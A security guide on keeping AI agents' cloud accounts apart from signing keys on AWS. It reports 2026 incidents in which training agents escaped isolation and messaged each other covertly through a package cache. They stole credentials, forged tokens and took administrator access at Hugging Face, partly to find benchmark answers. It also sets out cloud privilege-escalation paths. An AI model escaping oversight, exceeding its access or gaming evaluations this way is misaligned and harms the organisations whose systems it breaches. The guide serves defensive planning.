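# Keeping AI agents' cloud accounts separate from signing keys

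## Cloud accounts, roles and signing keys

Many organisations run AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next, in the same clouds where they keep the cryptographic keys that sign their software, login tokens and payments. Separating the agents from the keys means setting up the cloud so that an agent cannot cause any of those keys to sign something, even if it is tricked into trying. The terms below come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, which has the most explicit account model. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have rough equivalents for most of them.

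### What a signing key does

A signing key is the private half of a key pair. It turns a message into a signature, a short string of bytes. The owner can give anyone the public key, which checks the signature. According to AWS's *sign*, the reference entry for its signing command, anyone with the public key can verify that this particular private key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. This check does not show who asked for the signature or why.

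A software vendor signs each release, and its customers' computers install an update only if the signature is valid. Anyone who can get the vendor's signature on a file of their choosing can therefore ship that file to every customer as the vendor's work. Login tokens work in a similar way. When an employee signs in, a login server issues and signs a token, a short statement of who she is and when the statement expires. The company's other applications accept the token and let her in. Anyone who can use the server's signing key can sign in as her or as the chief administrator. On a blockchain, the network moves funds out of an address when it receives a valid signature from that address's key, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

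Misuse of a signing key is hard to undo because signatures are checked on machines that the key's owner does not control. A wrongly signed release stays valid on each customer's computer until that computer stops trusting the key, which also invalidates every genuine release signed with it. The owner also cannot easily tell the bad signatures from the good. AWS points out that signatures include no timestamp, so one made during a break-in looks just like one made the year before, unless a separate timestamping service recorded the date. AWS recommends limiting the time for which a signature is effective. That suits login tokens, which can expire within hours, but works poorly for software, which customers may install years after the vendor signed it.

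If a signing key is stored as an ordinary file on a build machine, anyone who can read the file can copy the key. A key service such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) removes that danger. KMS creates the private key inside the service and never lets it leave unencrypted, so a program that needs a signature has to call AWS. The service runs on hardware security modules, which are dedicated appliances for cryptographic work. A module decrypts the key only in its own volatile memory, for the few milliseconds an operation takes, and AWS states that nobody, including its own operators, can view or export the key. An organisation that creates a key elsewhere and imports it remains responsible for any copy it kept.

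To request a signature, a program sends the key's identifier, the algorithm and a message of up to 4,096 bytes. A software release is far larger, so the program first reduces it to a digest, a fixed-length fingerprint. KMS signs the digest if the caller has permission to sign. Because KMS never receives the release itself, it cannot distinguish the digest of a genuine release from the digest of malware.

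A key service protects very well against theft of the key but hardly at all against misuse by a caller who has permission to use it. Such a caller can collect signatures for as long as the permission lasts, and those signatures remain valid after it ends. The key's security therefore depends on who holds that permission.

### Accounts, principals and policies

A cloud account holds resources (machines, databases, storage, keys) and the identities that can use them. AWS states that two accounts have no access to each other by default, even when one company owns both, and that any access must be explicitly allowed. AWS (2025) recommends several accounts over one, says the right number ranges from a few to thousands, and charges for resource use rather than per account. Using several accounts helps security because a threat in one should stay "within an AWS account without affecting others".

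A principal is any identity that can make a request to the cloud. It may be a human user, a program acting under a role, or one of the provider's own services. Each account also has a root user with full access to it.

A role is an identity that has permissions but no permanent password or access key. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM is Identity and Access Management, the permission system) explains that any trusted principal can take on, or "assume", a role, whereas a user belongs to one person. Whoever assumes a role receives temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, these last from a few minutes to several hours, and AWS rejects them after they expire.

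Policies are documents that set out permissions. An identity policy attaches to a user or role and lists what that identity may do. A resource policy attaches to a resource and must specify who may use it (the principal) and how. A key's resource policy is called its key policy. A role's resource policy is called its trust policy, and it lists the principals that may take on the role. A role needs both a trust policy and an identity policy because, as AWS puts it, a role is both an identity and a resource.

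### Taking on a role, step by step

Suppose a release program runs in account A and needs a signature from a key in account B. The owner of account B has created a role there called ReleaseSigner and allowed it to sign with the key. The program already runs under its own role in account A and has temporary credentials for that role.

1. The program sends a request to AWS's Security Token Service. The request contains the full name of ReleaseSigner and a label for the session, which account B can record in its logs. The program may also ask for a certain duration, or attach a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions for this session and can never widen them.
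2. AWS checks both accounts. In account A, the identity policy on the program's role must allow it to take on ReleaseSigner. In account B, the trust policy on ReleaseSigner must list the program's role, or else account A as a whole. The trust policy can add conditions, such as a code from a multi-factor device.
3. The Security Token Service returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token. AWS's *assume-role* gives the permitted lifetime as 15 minutes to 12 hours, with one hour as the default. Here one hour is also the ceiling, because the program used one role to take on another, which AWS calls role chaining.
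4. The program writes its call to KMS, computes a signature over the call with the temporary credentials, and adds the result to the request. This signature only authenticates the call. It is a different thing from the signature that the program wants for the release.
5. AWS repeats the computation to verify the caller, checks what ReleaseSigner may do, and has KMS sign the digest.

By the fifth step, the program has set aside its own permissions and acts as a principal of account B, so AWS evaluates its call to the key under the rules for requests within one account. The boundary between the accounts mattered only in the second step. An overly permissive trust policy on ReleaseSigner therefore exposes the key just as an overly permissive key policy would. Because the trust policy is attached to the role, someone reviewing the key may never see it. Role chaining adds to the risk because a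 role that cannot use the key may still be able to assume one that can.

Short-lived credentials limit a thief who has copied them and then lost access to the machine. They do little to stop a program that stays on the machine, because it can request new credentials before the old ones expire, for as long as it keeps its permission.

### When one permission is enough

According to AWS (2025), a request from anyone but the root user fails unless a policy allows it, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every permission. The number of policies that must allow the request depends on whether the caller and the target are in the same account.

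When a request crosses accounts, AWS evaluates it in both accounts and allows it only if both evaluations return Allow. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer whose role is in one account and who wants to save a file in another. His role's policy lets him write to a production storage bucket, and that bucket's policy lists his role, so the request succeeds. When he tries to save the file to the log bucket by mistake, the request fails because his role's policy denies him access to logs. It would fail even without that denial, because the log bucket has no policy granting him access.

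Within a single account, AWS usually allows a request if either the identity policy or the resource policy allows it and the other doesn't deny it. Roles and keys are exceptions, because trust policies and key policies must always permit the access. The table covers only cases where no policy contains an explicit denial.

| Caller's identity policy allows it | Target's resource policy allows it | Same account, most resources | Same account, role or key | Different accounts |
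|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| No | Yes | Allow, if it lists the caller itself | Allow, if it lists the caller itself | Deny |
| No | No | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The third row has a condition because a resource policy can list a whole account instead of a particular user or role. Listing the account lets its administrators grant access through identity policies, but doesn't by itself give any individual principal access.

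A key is less protected from other principals in its own account than this table suggests, because of the default policy AWS applies when nobody specifies one. AWS's *Default key policy* describes a single statement that permits the owning account to grant every operation on the key through identity policies. The table's second column is therefore "Yes" for every principal in the account, and the identity policy alone decides access. In AWS's example, KMS refuses to let Alice use a key in her own account. The key has the default policy, and she lacks only an identity policy that grants her access. Anyone who can write identity policies in that account could quickly add one.

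An owner can delete the key policy's default statement and list the permitted roles one by one. This helps, but if the policy lists only one user and an administrator deletes that user, nobody can manage the key until AWS Support restores access. The key's administrators still pose a risk. They have no permission to sign, but they can rewrite the key policy, and AWS warns that they can use this to give themselves permissions the policy withheld. Within one account, the safety of a key therefore depends on every principal that can edit a policy there, and on every principal that can assume the role of such a principal.

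Suppose an agent has gained full control of the account it runs in. It can write itself any identity policy, which turns the first column to "Yes". If the key is in that account under the default policy, the agent can sign. If the key is in a different account, and no key policy or trust policy there admits the agent's account, the request is still denied, whatever the agent writes in its own account. The agent could then sign only if somebody with authority in the key's account also made a mistake. Some operations never work across accounts. AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026) gives the example of scheduling a key for deletion, which fails for a user from another account even if the key policy allows it.

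The owner of a key can lose this advantage by granting access too broadly. If the key policy lists the agents' whole account instead of the one role that needs the key, that account's administrators can choose who signs, and so can an agent that has taken over the account. Using an asterisk as the principal, without conditions, is worse because it lets identities in any AWS account use the key if their own policies allow it. A newer risk comes from AWS Resource Access Manager, a tool for sharing resources between accounts. A key shared this way gets a second key policy, which AWS evaluates together with the first, so a reviewer who reads only the first can miss an outsider's access. Organisation-wide policies can prevent some of these mistakes, but the two-sided check works without them.

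### Why agents need a boundary of their own

Ordinary programs routinely share cloud accounts with sensitive resources, and AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* comes close to saying that agents can too. It treats an agent as an application like any other. The model only returns text, the program around it carries out the actions under a role, and the controls on that role "do not change based on what the model thinks". This is right as a description of the permission check, and it is a good reason to rely on cloud permissions over instructions in a prompt. A model that disregards an instruction never to sign anything still cannot sign without the permission.

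But the check is only as good as the permissions it relies on, and people grant permissions based on what they expect a program to do with them. That is harder to predict for an agent. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, observe that developers of traditional software largely fix its steps in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps as it runs, based on the task and what it reads. An administrator can study an ordinary program and form a fair idea of which permissions it will use, but the only prudent assumption about an agent is that it will eventually use any permission it has.

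One reason is that agents run code they have just written. No colleague has reviewed it, and it may never run again in the same form. Every application on an AWS virtual machine can access the machine's temporary credentials, so a script the agent has just written has the same cloud access as the agent.

Agents also read text from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that retrieves the text may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no account, password or contact with the agent. Kim and colleagues regard such an outsider as the most constrained of the attackers they consider, but still highly realistic. They also list malicious software packages, which need not contain instructions and do their damage when an agent uses them. In both cases, the attacker gains some use of the permissions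 attached to the agent's role.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by pursuing its task through unintended means. For example, an agent might be told to publish a release by evening. The signing step fails because the agent lacks permission, so it finds another role it can assume, which an engineer set up for a different purpose and forgot. Every step is within the agent's permissions, but no human approved the resulting signature. Agents have already used credentials within their reach in ways nobody intended.

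Better models and filters may make each of these events rarer, but that isn't enough, because a signature is hard to take back. The goal is to leave no chain of permitted or possible steps from any agent principal to a signing key.

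## What AI agents have done with credentials within their reach

The best-documented case ran from May to July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped an isolated research environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. No person directed the individual steps. Both companies published accounts, OpenAI in a technical report and Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two research organisations, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but only from 26 June to 13 July. The evidence for later events is OpenAI's own account, which it asked outside advisers to help validate.

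### The shared package-cache credential

OpenAI's research workloads mostly ran in containers without direct internet access. OpenAI ran a package cache, JFrog's Artifactory, so that agents could still install software. This server fetched packages from the internet and kept copies for internal use, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. The agent tried to make the cache fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note in the cache asking any other agent to upload it. From 13 May more agents found such notes and answered them, and the cache became a message board between workloads that were supposed to have no contact with each other. OpenAI states that the agents exploited no flaw and used the shared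 credential, which was intended for downloading packages.

On 26 June agents used the shared credential and a flaw in the cache software to obtain administrator credentials for the cache. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to a security evaluation and said there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the cache failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found an administrator-level break-in. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the cache, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions.

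Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt cache, and they soon had a new message board, this time written in folder names. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on it. Removing the credential had closed one route to administrator rights, but every workload could still reach the cache and the cache could still reach the internet, so agents needed only another flaw in the cache to get online. OpenAI eventually removed the cache from that environment.

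### What the agents were after

The July agents were trying to score well on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents stuck on them inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. It still collected credentials. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public traces, reports that one agent labelled server resources and credentials "LOOT".

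The test conditions explain part of this. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype trained for persistence. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which agents had the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product. These agents attacked out-of-scope infrastructure at less than 1% of the baseline rate.

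That is a large reduction, but there are two reasons not to rely on it to protect a signing key. The first attempt on the package cache came during a spreadsheet task, so the behaviour can occur outside a hacking test. An attacker using their own agent also has no reason to leave its safeguards on.

### From public tokens to cluster administrator

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed writing, and posted them to the message board. The tokens gave access to ordinary user accounts, with no rights inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, but they let the agents publish datasets, which Hugging Face's production machines processed automatically. A flaw in that processing caused a machine to return its local files, including the settings that held its passwords and cloud keys. A second flaw let the agents run commands.

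The affected machines belonged to clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. A cluster's administrator controls everything on it. The fullest list of what the agents found there is in *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's report by Delinea, a company that sells credential management.

| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it gave them |
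|---|---|---|
| Container's service token | A file that Kubernetes places in every container by default | First access to the cluster's control interface |
| Machine role's temporary credentials | The cloud's metadata service, which the container could reach | The machine's own identity in the cluster |
| Static database password | The worker's environment settings | Read access to an internal operational database |
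| 136 keys in one secret object | The cluster's secret store | The network-enrolment key and the connector credential, among others |
| Network-enrolment key | The 136-key object | 181 enrolments of outside devices in the company's private network |
| Connector credential shared across clusters | The 136-key object | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second |
| Token-signing key | The harvested secrets | Valid identity tokens on demand |

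Delinea breaks the chain into twelve steps. Ten were reads, and in the other two the agents created tokens from material they had already read. The agents never had to defeat a login control. Multi-factor authentication would not have helped, because the stolen credentials belonged to machines, which use them without a person involved.

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in a single container to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. One reason was that a single permission check protected all 136 keys. Another was that Hugging Face had put the same connector credential in the highest administrator group in every cluster that used it, so stealing it once gave administrator access to all of them. Besides the 136 keys, agents collected secrets from machines in four cloud regions on 12 July, including production database credentials,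 a cloud service account key and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

The machine role's credentials were temporary, as AWS recommends, but the agents copied them out and used them before they expired. The requests came from the networks of two outside hosting companies, and nothing checked their origin.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most did not advance the attack. Delinea counts only 271 in the three phases that reached the internal systems. In conclusions quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have used: unsafe processing of datasets, exposed machine credentials, overly broad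 access and passwords that never expire.

The agents added the persistence to try thousands of combinations. Security teams often accept a small weakness because an attacker could exploit it only in combination with several others. An agent can search for such combinations with little effort, so a review has to trace whole attack paths as well as judge each permission separately. OpenAI draws the same conclusion in its report.

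The agents got into Hugging Face because it accepted files from outside and processed them on machines that held powerful credentials. They needed no cloud role linking the two companies, and AWS's rule that both accounts must allow a cross-account request did not apply. A separate account for signing keys is exposed in the same way if anything in it processes material that an agent can write.

### The barriers that held

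Several controls did stop the agents at Hugging Face. Delinea lists five:

- **The main production database.** It accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the agents' two attempts timed out. OpenAI mentions production database credentials among the stolen secrets, so the agents may have held a valid password for a server they couldn't reach.
- **Changes to cloud resources.** The machine role's policy denied every cloud request that would have changed something. The agents had sent the destructive requests as dry runs, which only test whether a request would succeed, so they may have been probing their limits without meaning to go further.
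- **The credential store and cluster keys.** The agents attempted 84 operations on these and got a denial each time.
- **The build pipeline.** Execution policies prevented a takeover of the system that automatically tests and builds the company's software.
- **Requests for machine credentials.** An allowlist of web addresses blocked early attempts to make a worker fetch them. This only delayed the agents, who later obtained the credentials by running code on the worker.

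The agents came closer to compromising the build pipeline than Delinea's list suggests. OpenAI reports that agents changed a private source repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and triggered an automated job that ran their code and made a network call. Nobody merged the change or released anything from it. But in many organisations, the jobs that build software also have permission to sign it. An agent that can start such a job with its own code may be able to get a signature without access to the key itself.

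All five controls worked even though no one had noticed the attack. Human response was slower. Hugging Face's monitoring software correctly connected the signals and identified an attack, but it didn't rate the alert serious enough to call the on-call team. Detection ended the intrusion only after about two and a half days.

### Two stolen signing keys

Agents stole a signing key from each company, and both keys signed access tokens. OpenAI reports no theft of keys that sign software releases or payments. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

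The agents were using the Hugging Face key by 12 July. OpenAI reports that an agent forged a token with it and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Delinea, summarising Hugging Face, writes that the forged tokens were only seen being used to read the agent's own private datasets. The two versions differ on whose data the agents read, but in both, Hugging Face's systems accepted forged tokens. Hugging Face has since replaced the key.

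The second key belonged to OpenAI's package cache, which used it to sign its login tokens. On 13 July, agents exploited another flaw to run code inside the cache. They read the key, copied it to an outside site and forged an administrator token. Half an hour later they were using the token to list the cache's users and permissions.

The key still worked six days later, on 19 July, when agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found it in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. The earlier activity had left it there, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The agents made a new administrator token, and the cache accepted it. As OpenAI points out, agents that can create new credentials at will don't need to keep a hidden program running on the target.

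If a key service had held the signing key, agents in control of the cache on 13 July could still have requested signatures, because the cache would have had permission to do so. But they could not have taken the key, so the agents of 19 July would have had no key to find. To get signatures, those agents would have had to break into the cache again or find another caller with permission to sign.

The later agents used a recently published flaw to take over the machine running the cache, became administrators of the surrounding cluster, and stole tokens from the platform that ran automated builds for the research environment. They used cloud credentials they had gathered to list and read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud-hosted secrets store, including the cache's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

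The first alert that day came at 12:03 UTC. The agents had read the secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. If one of those 956 entries had been a private key for signing releases, the agents would have had a copy almost three hours before anyone began to stop them.

OpenAI also found an attempt to replace trusted software. Starting on 9 July, agents got the cache to store their own container image under a trusted image's name. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have received theirs, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A build server using the same cache would have been exposed to the same substitution, even in a separate account with correct permissions.

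### Cases outside OpenAI

The incident led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to examine its own evaluations. According to Delinea's summary of what Anthropic then disclosed, three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Some of the techniques were as basic as exploiting weak passwords. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one developer's models and doesn't depend on finding new flaws.

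Attackers have also used AI deliberately. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* gives a second-hand account of an intrusion that Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed on 10 May 2026. An attacker broke into an internet-facing data-analysis notebook. An agent then took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them to retrieve a private login key from AWS's secrets store, and then copied a database, all in under an hour. Any caller with permission to read a key in AWS's secrets store receives the key itself, whereas the key service described earlier never releases its keys.

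Brucato and Clark (2026), researchers at Sysdig, describe an earlier intrusion in much more detail in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. On 28 November 2025, a person attacked an AWS account, apparently using a language model to write code and help make decisions. The evidence for the model's part is indirect. The attacker worked very fast, named one session "claude-session", and used code that referred to a repository that does not exist. A skilled attacker with prepared scripts might have matched the speed.

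The attacker started with a user's access keys, which the victim had left in publicly readable storage. That user could read much of the account and change the code of small programs that AWS runs on demand. One of those programs ran under a role with administrator rights. The attacker replaced its code so that it created new access keys for an existing administrator and returned them. The attacker had these keys eight minutes after stealing the first credentials. After eleven minutes the attacker had also created a new user with full administrator rights. The victim cut off access after one hour and 51 minutes.

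Someone reading trust policies could easily miss a path like the replaced program. The stolen user account had permission to edit the program's code, which was enough to use everything the program's administrator role could do. The account did not need to take on the role itself, so it didn't matter whom the role's trust policy listed. Likewise, anyone who can change a program that has permission to sign can get signatures.

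Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the attack, made up of five users and 14 sessions under six roles. Counting each role once, the attacker controlled eleven distinct identities. The account's own settings allowed the attacker to take on several of the roles. Spreading the work over many identities made the attack harder to trace, and revoking any single one would have left the attacker with the others.

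Every listed attempt to enter another account failed. This fits the account model, but it is weak evidence that the boundary would stop a determined attacker, because none of the attempts tested a real trust relationship between two of the victim's accounts. Two of the account numbers were simple runs of digits, probably invented by the language model, and a third matched no account in the victim's organisation. The attacker also tried a standard administrator role in the organisation's management account, where AWS does not create that role.

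Brucato and Clark mention AWS's key service only among the services whose contents the attacker listed, and they report no signatures. Lack of permission would not have prevented signing, because from the eighth minute the attacker had administrator access, which was enough to use any signing key in that account under the default key policy.

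## Choosing the account layout

An account boundary keeps out only principals outside the account, so the right layout depends on where an organisation stores its keys and where its agents run. Listing either set of locations takes more work than it seems to.

### Listing the keys and the agents

KMS lists the keys it holds in each account and region. It is harder to find keys stored in files on build machines, in a secrets store, in a build system's settings, or inside products the organisation bought. A list of KMS keys would not have included the package cache's token-signing key, which agents stole in July 2026.

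The list should record who may use each key and who actually does. A caller that appears in the policy but never in the logs can probably lose its permission. The list should also include an estimate of the damage one forged signature could do, based on how many people or machines would accept it, for how long, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

Larkfield, an invented company, sells payroll software to 9,000 customers. It also pays some contractors in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. It has three signing keys.

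| Key | Who uses it | How often | Cost of one forged signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release key | Release program | Two or three times a week | Malware on customers' computers, until each stops trusting the key |
| Login key | Login server | Thousands of times an hour | Access to any customer's payroll data until the token expires |
| Payment key | Payment program | About 20 times a day | Up to $250,000, with no way to recover it |

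Larkfield limits the payment loss by never keeping more than $250,000 at that address. That limit holds even if every cloud policy fails.

The company runs 40 agents. Twenty-four write and test code: 16 in cloud containers, five inside build jobs and three on engineers' laptops. Ten answer support mail through a hosted agent service, and six prepare payments. For each agent, Larkfield records the account it runs in, its role, and what text or code it receives from outsiders.

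Build jobs and hosted services are easy to miss because nobody set up a machine for them, but a hosted agent still acts under some identity. AWS's hosted runtime uses an ordinary role, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*. Another vendor's service may use a stored credential or a role that trusts the vendor's account.

Laptop access matters even more because, as AWS points out, an agent on a laptop inherits its user's files, credentials and network access. If one of Larkfield's engineers can sign in to the key account, the agent on her laptop may be able to get in too, whatever the account layout.

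### One account with separate roles

The simplest layout keeps everything in one account and gives the agents and the signing programs different roles. AWS recommends giving each type of agent its own role and tagging it as an agent's role. An organisation-wide policy can then stop any principal with that tag from taking on a role meant for a human operator.

This stops an agent that has only the permissions it was meant to have. It fails if the agent can edit a policy, create a role without the tag, or change a program that runs under a stronger role, as the November 2025 attacker did. The agents also share the account's quotas and request limits with everything else in it, so a flood of requests from them could delay genuine work.

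A single account is the easiest layout to run because it has only one set of policies, logs and networks. In an earlier version of its architecture for generative AI, AWS called a single account with roles viable for firms that mainly use ready-made models. That advice was about who may query which model, and a mistake there does much less harm than a forged release. For signing keys, one account is enough if nobody outside the firm relies on the signatures, as with a key for test builds that no customer's computer trusts. It is also enough if the agents only return text and have no cloud credentials.

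### Separate accounts in one organisation

On AWS, an organisation is a group of accounts under one management account. If the agents and the keys are in different member accounts, an agent can use a key only if both accounts allow it. Service control policies (SCPs), which limit what principals in member accounts may do, add a second barrier, and the agent cannot edit these policies from its own account.

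An agent might try to escape the organisation's controls by removing its account from the organisation. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends a service control policy (SCP) that prevents member accounts from leaving or closing themselves. Organisations created in the AWS console after 10 July 2026 have this policy automatically. Administrators have to add it to older organisations and to those created with other tools.

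The running cost is mostly labour. Each account needs logging, sign-on and some networking, and AWS warns that managing many accounts requires automation. This layout is enough for most companies, including Larkfield, as long as no agent can influence the accounts that govern the others.

### Separate organisations

Putting the signing keys in a second organisation keeps them out of reach of the first one's management account and central tools. AWS advises most customers to have one production organisation and one for testing, because keeping standards consistent across more organisations takes extra work. It lists exceptions such as acquisitions, separate bills and government data at different classification levels. It does not list protecting keys from agents, but the reasoning about classified data is similar, since an organisation gathers account names, bills and activity logs in one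 place, where its administrators can read them.

With a second organisation, the company has to run two management accounts, two sets of policies and two sign-on systems. It gains little if the same staff administer both organisations from the same laptops, or if one company directory controls access to both. A second organisation makes sense when agents help run the first, for example by writing its deployment templates or handling access requests. It also makes sense when a single forged signature could ruin the company.

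An existing key account can move to a new organisation, but it keeps the administrator role that trusts the old management account until somebody deletes that role.

### Dedicated hardware and keys outside the cloud

A company can also take its keys out of the cloud's permission system. With AWS CloudHSM, it rents whole hardware modules, each with its own users and passwords. An AWS administrator who has no module password can delete the module but cannot sign with the keys in it. But the signing program has to hold a module password, and anyone who copies that password and can reach the module over the network can sign. KMS needs no such password. The company also pays for each module by the hour and has to manage the backups and users itself.

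If the signing key is kept on a device in the company's own building, or on a card in a safe, cloud administrators cannot use it. Someone connects the device, checks the request and signs. This works well for a key that signs a few times a year. Larkfield could just about sign its releases this way, but not thousands of login tokens an hour. The person signing also sees just a digest, so the signature is only as trustworthy as the process that produced the digest.

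Confidential computing also uses special hardware, but against a different threat, the cloud operator. It encrypts a machine's memory so that the operator cannot read it. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one such machine. They assume an adversary who controls the cloud's infrastructure, including the network, the storage and the software that hosts the machines.

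Hiding an agent's memory from AWS does not stop the agent from using a permission to sign. Omega also checks every tool call against a policy that the agent cannot change, which could restrain an agent that has gone wrong. But a company can have this kind of permission check without encrypted memory. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as expected once verified, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

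### Paths through the management account and its delegates

When a company creates a member account through its organisation, AWS automatically adds a role named OrganizationAccountAccessRole to the account. The role has full administrative permissions, and AWS states that its scope includes all principals in the management account. A principal still needs permission in the management account to assume the role, but administrators there have that permission. An account that joins by invitation does not get the role automatically, according to AWS (2025).

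SCPs apply to someone who has entered the key account through this role, but they offer little protection because whoever controls the management account can write and remove SCPs. AWS notes that neither SCPs nor resource control policies (RCPs), which limit who may use resources in member accounts, affect the management account's own users, roles and resources. So no policy inside the organisation can restrain whoever controls that account. Larkfield can limit this access by deleting the role from its key account, or by restricting the role's trust policy to one emergency role.

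The root user is another way into a member account. If an organisation has turned on central root access, the management account, or a member account with delegated authority, can delete a member account's root credentials, which also deactivates the multi-factor device. The same administrator can then allow password recovery, which lets anyone who can read the root user's email set a new password.

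The root address of the key account needs a mailbox that no agent can read. Larkfield's support agents read incoming mail, so if the root address forwarded to a shared support mailbox, they would receive the reset link.

Central deployment tools can change the key account without anyone signing in to it. AWS CloudFormation StackSets, for example, installs the same template in many accounts. Once the company activates it for the organisation, AWS creates a role for the tool in each target account, and the management account and delegated administrators can deploy across the organisation. A template can create roles and policies, so one extra entry could give an outsider a role in the key account. An agent that writes the templates could add that entry without having permission to deploy, if a tired reviewer approved it.

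Central sign-on decides which employees can enter which accounts. AWS's *Delegated administration* explains that a delegated sign-on administrator can assign users and groups to member accounts. Anyone who can change a group's membership can therefore change who gets into the accounts assigned to it. For this reason, AWS recommends assigning individual users, not groups, to the management account, and the same precaution suits a key account. Otherwise, a single group change by an agent that handles helpdesk requests such as "please add me to the finance group" might give access to a key. Datadog Security Labs describes an attacker who disabled several organisation-wide services and used central sign-on to keep access.

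A management account can delegate the administration of services such as sign-on and deployment to a member account, called a delegated administrator. AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators* recommends this so that fewer people need to use the management account, and places the administration of security services in one Security Tooling account. This is sound advice, but it creates another account with power over the keys.

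In *Out of Sight, Beneath the Surface*, Zamir (2025) examined a ready-made AWS policy meant for administrators of GuardDuty, a threat-detection service. The policy let its holder make any member account the delegated administrator of any supported service, not only GuardDuty.

An attacker who controlled a principal with that policy in the management account, and also any member account, could proceed as follows:

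1. The attacker registers the captured member account, perhaps a neglected test account, as the administrator of central sign-on. This works only if no other account already has that job.
2. From the captured account, the attacker adds a user to a privileged group, or resets the password of a user who can administer the management account.
3. The attacker signs in as that user and controls the organisation.

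AWS says that a delegated sign-on administrator cannot manage access to the management account. The second step gets around that limit by taking over a user or group that already has access. AWS has since issued a corrected policy, but Zamir advises companies to check that none of their principals still uses the old version.

Zamir works for Cymulate, a company that sells attack simulations, and reports no real attack of this kind. The attacker would also need some access to the management account, where the default administrator role may already offer a shorter route. The scenario is more important as a warning about test accounts, which companies often guard loosely and are likely to use for trying out new agents. One of Zamir's remedies is to delegate central sign-on to a locked-down account, even if the company doesn't otherwise plan to delegate it, because only one account can be its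 delegated administrator. This would not protect StackSets, for which AWS allows several delegated administrators.

Larkfield should therefore treat as part of the signing-key side both the management account and every account with delegated power over sign-on, deployment or root access. No agent should run in those accounts, and they should deploy nothing an agent has written without careful review.

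### AWS's advice for agents

AWS's general security advice, *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts*, strongly recommends separate accounts and rates the risk of not using them as high. Elsewhere AWS calls accounts "a hard boundary".

AWS's guidance for agents takes a different approach. *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* sorts agents into public, internal and privileged zones and separates the zones with private networks and identity policies. It does not mention separate accounts. *Appendix A*, the guidance's full list of practices, contains 30 on security, and none has account separation in its title.

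The two sets of advice address different problems. The zones stop a compromised agent from giving instructions to a more powerful one. Larkfield needs that too, since its support agents read strangers' mail and its finance agents prepare payments. AWS also presents the agent guidance as an addition to ordinary practice, writing in a separate article that the full set of traditional security controls still applies to agents. AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* describes an architecture that puts agents in a dedicated account, apart from the business application.

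Still, a team that read only the agent guidance could put a privileged agent and a signing key in one account, on two networks, and believe it had separated them. The network boundary gives a key in KMS little protection, because KMS is a service outside both networks. It accepts requests from any network that can reach it, as long as the caller has valid credentials and no policy restricts where requests may come from. Larkfield should use zones to separate its agents from each other, and accounts to separate them from its keys.

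### The case against more accounts

More accounts can make a cloud less safe. Every connection between two accounts needs a policy on both sides, and an engineer who can't get a policy to work may loosen it until it does. Nobody can keep track of fifty accounts unaided, so the company buys or builds central tools to manage them, and anyone who takes over those tools may be able to get into every account. AWS warns that overly complicated structures are hard to understand and maintain, and recommends starting small.

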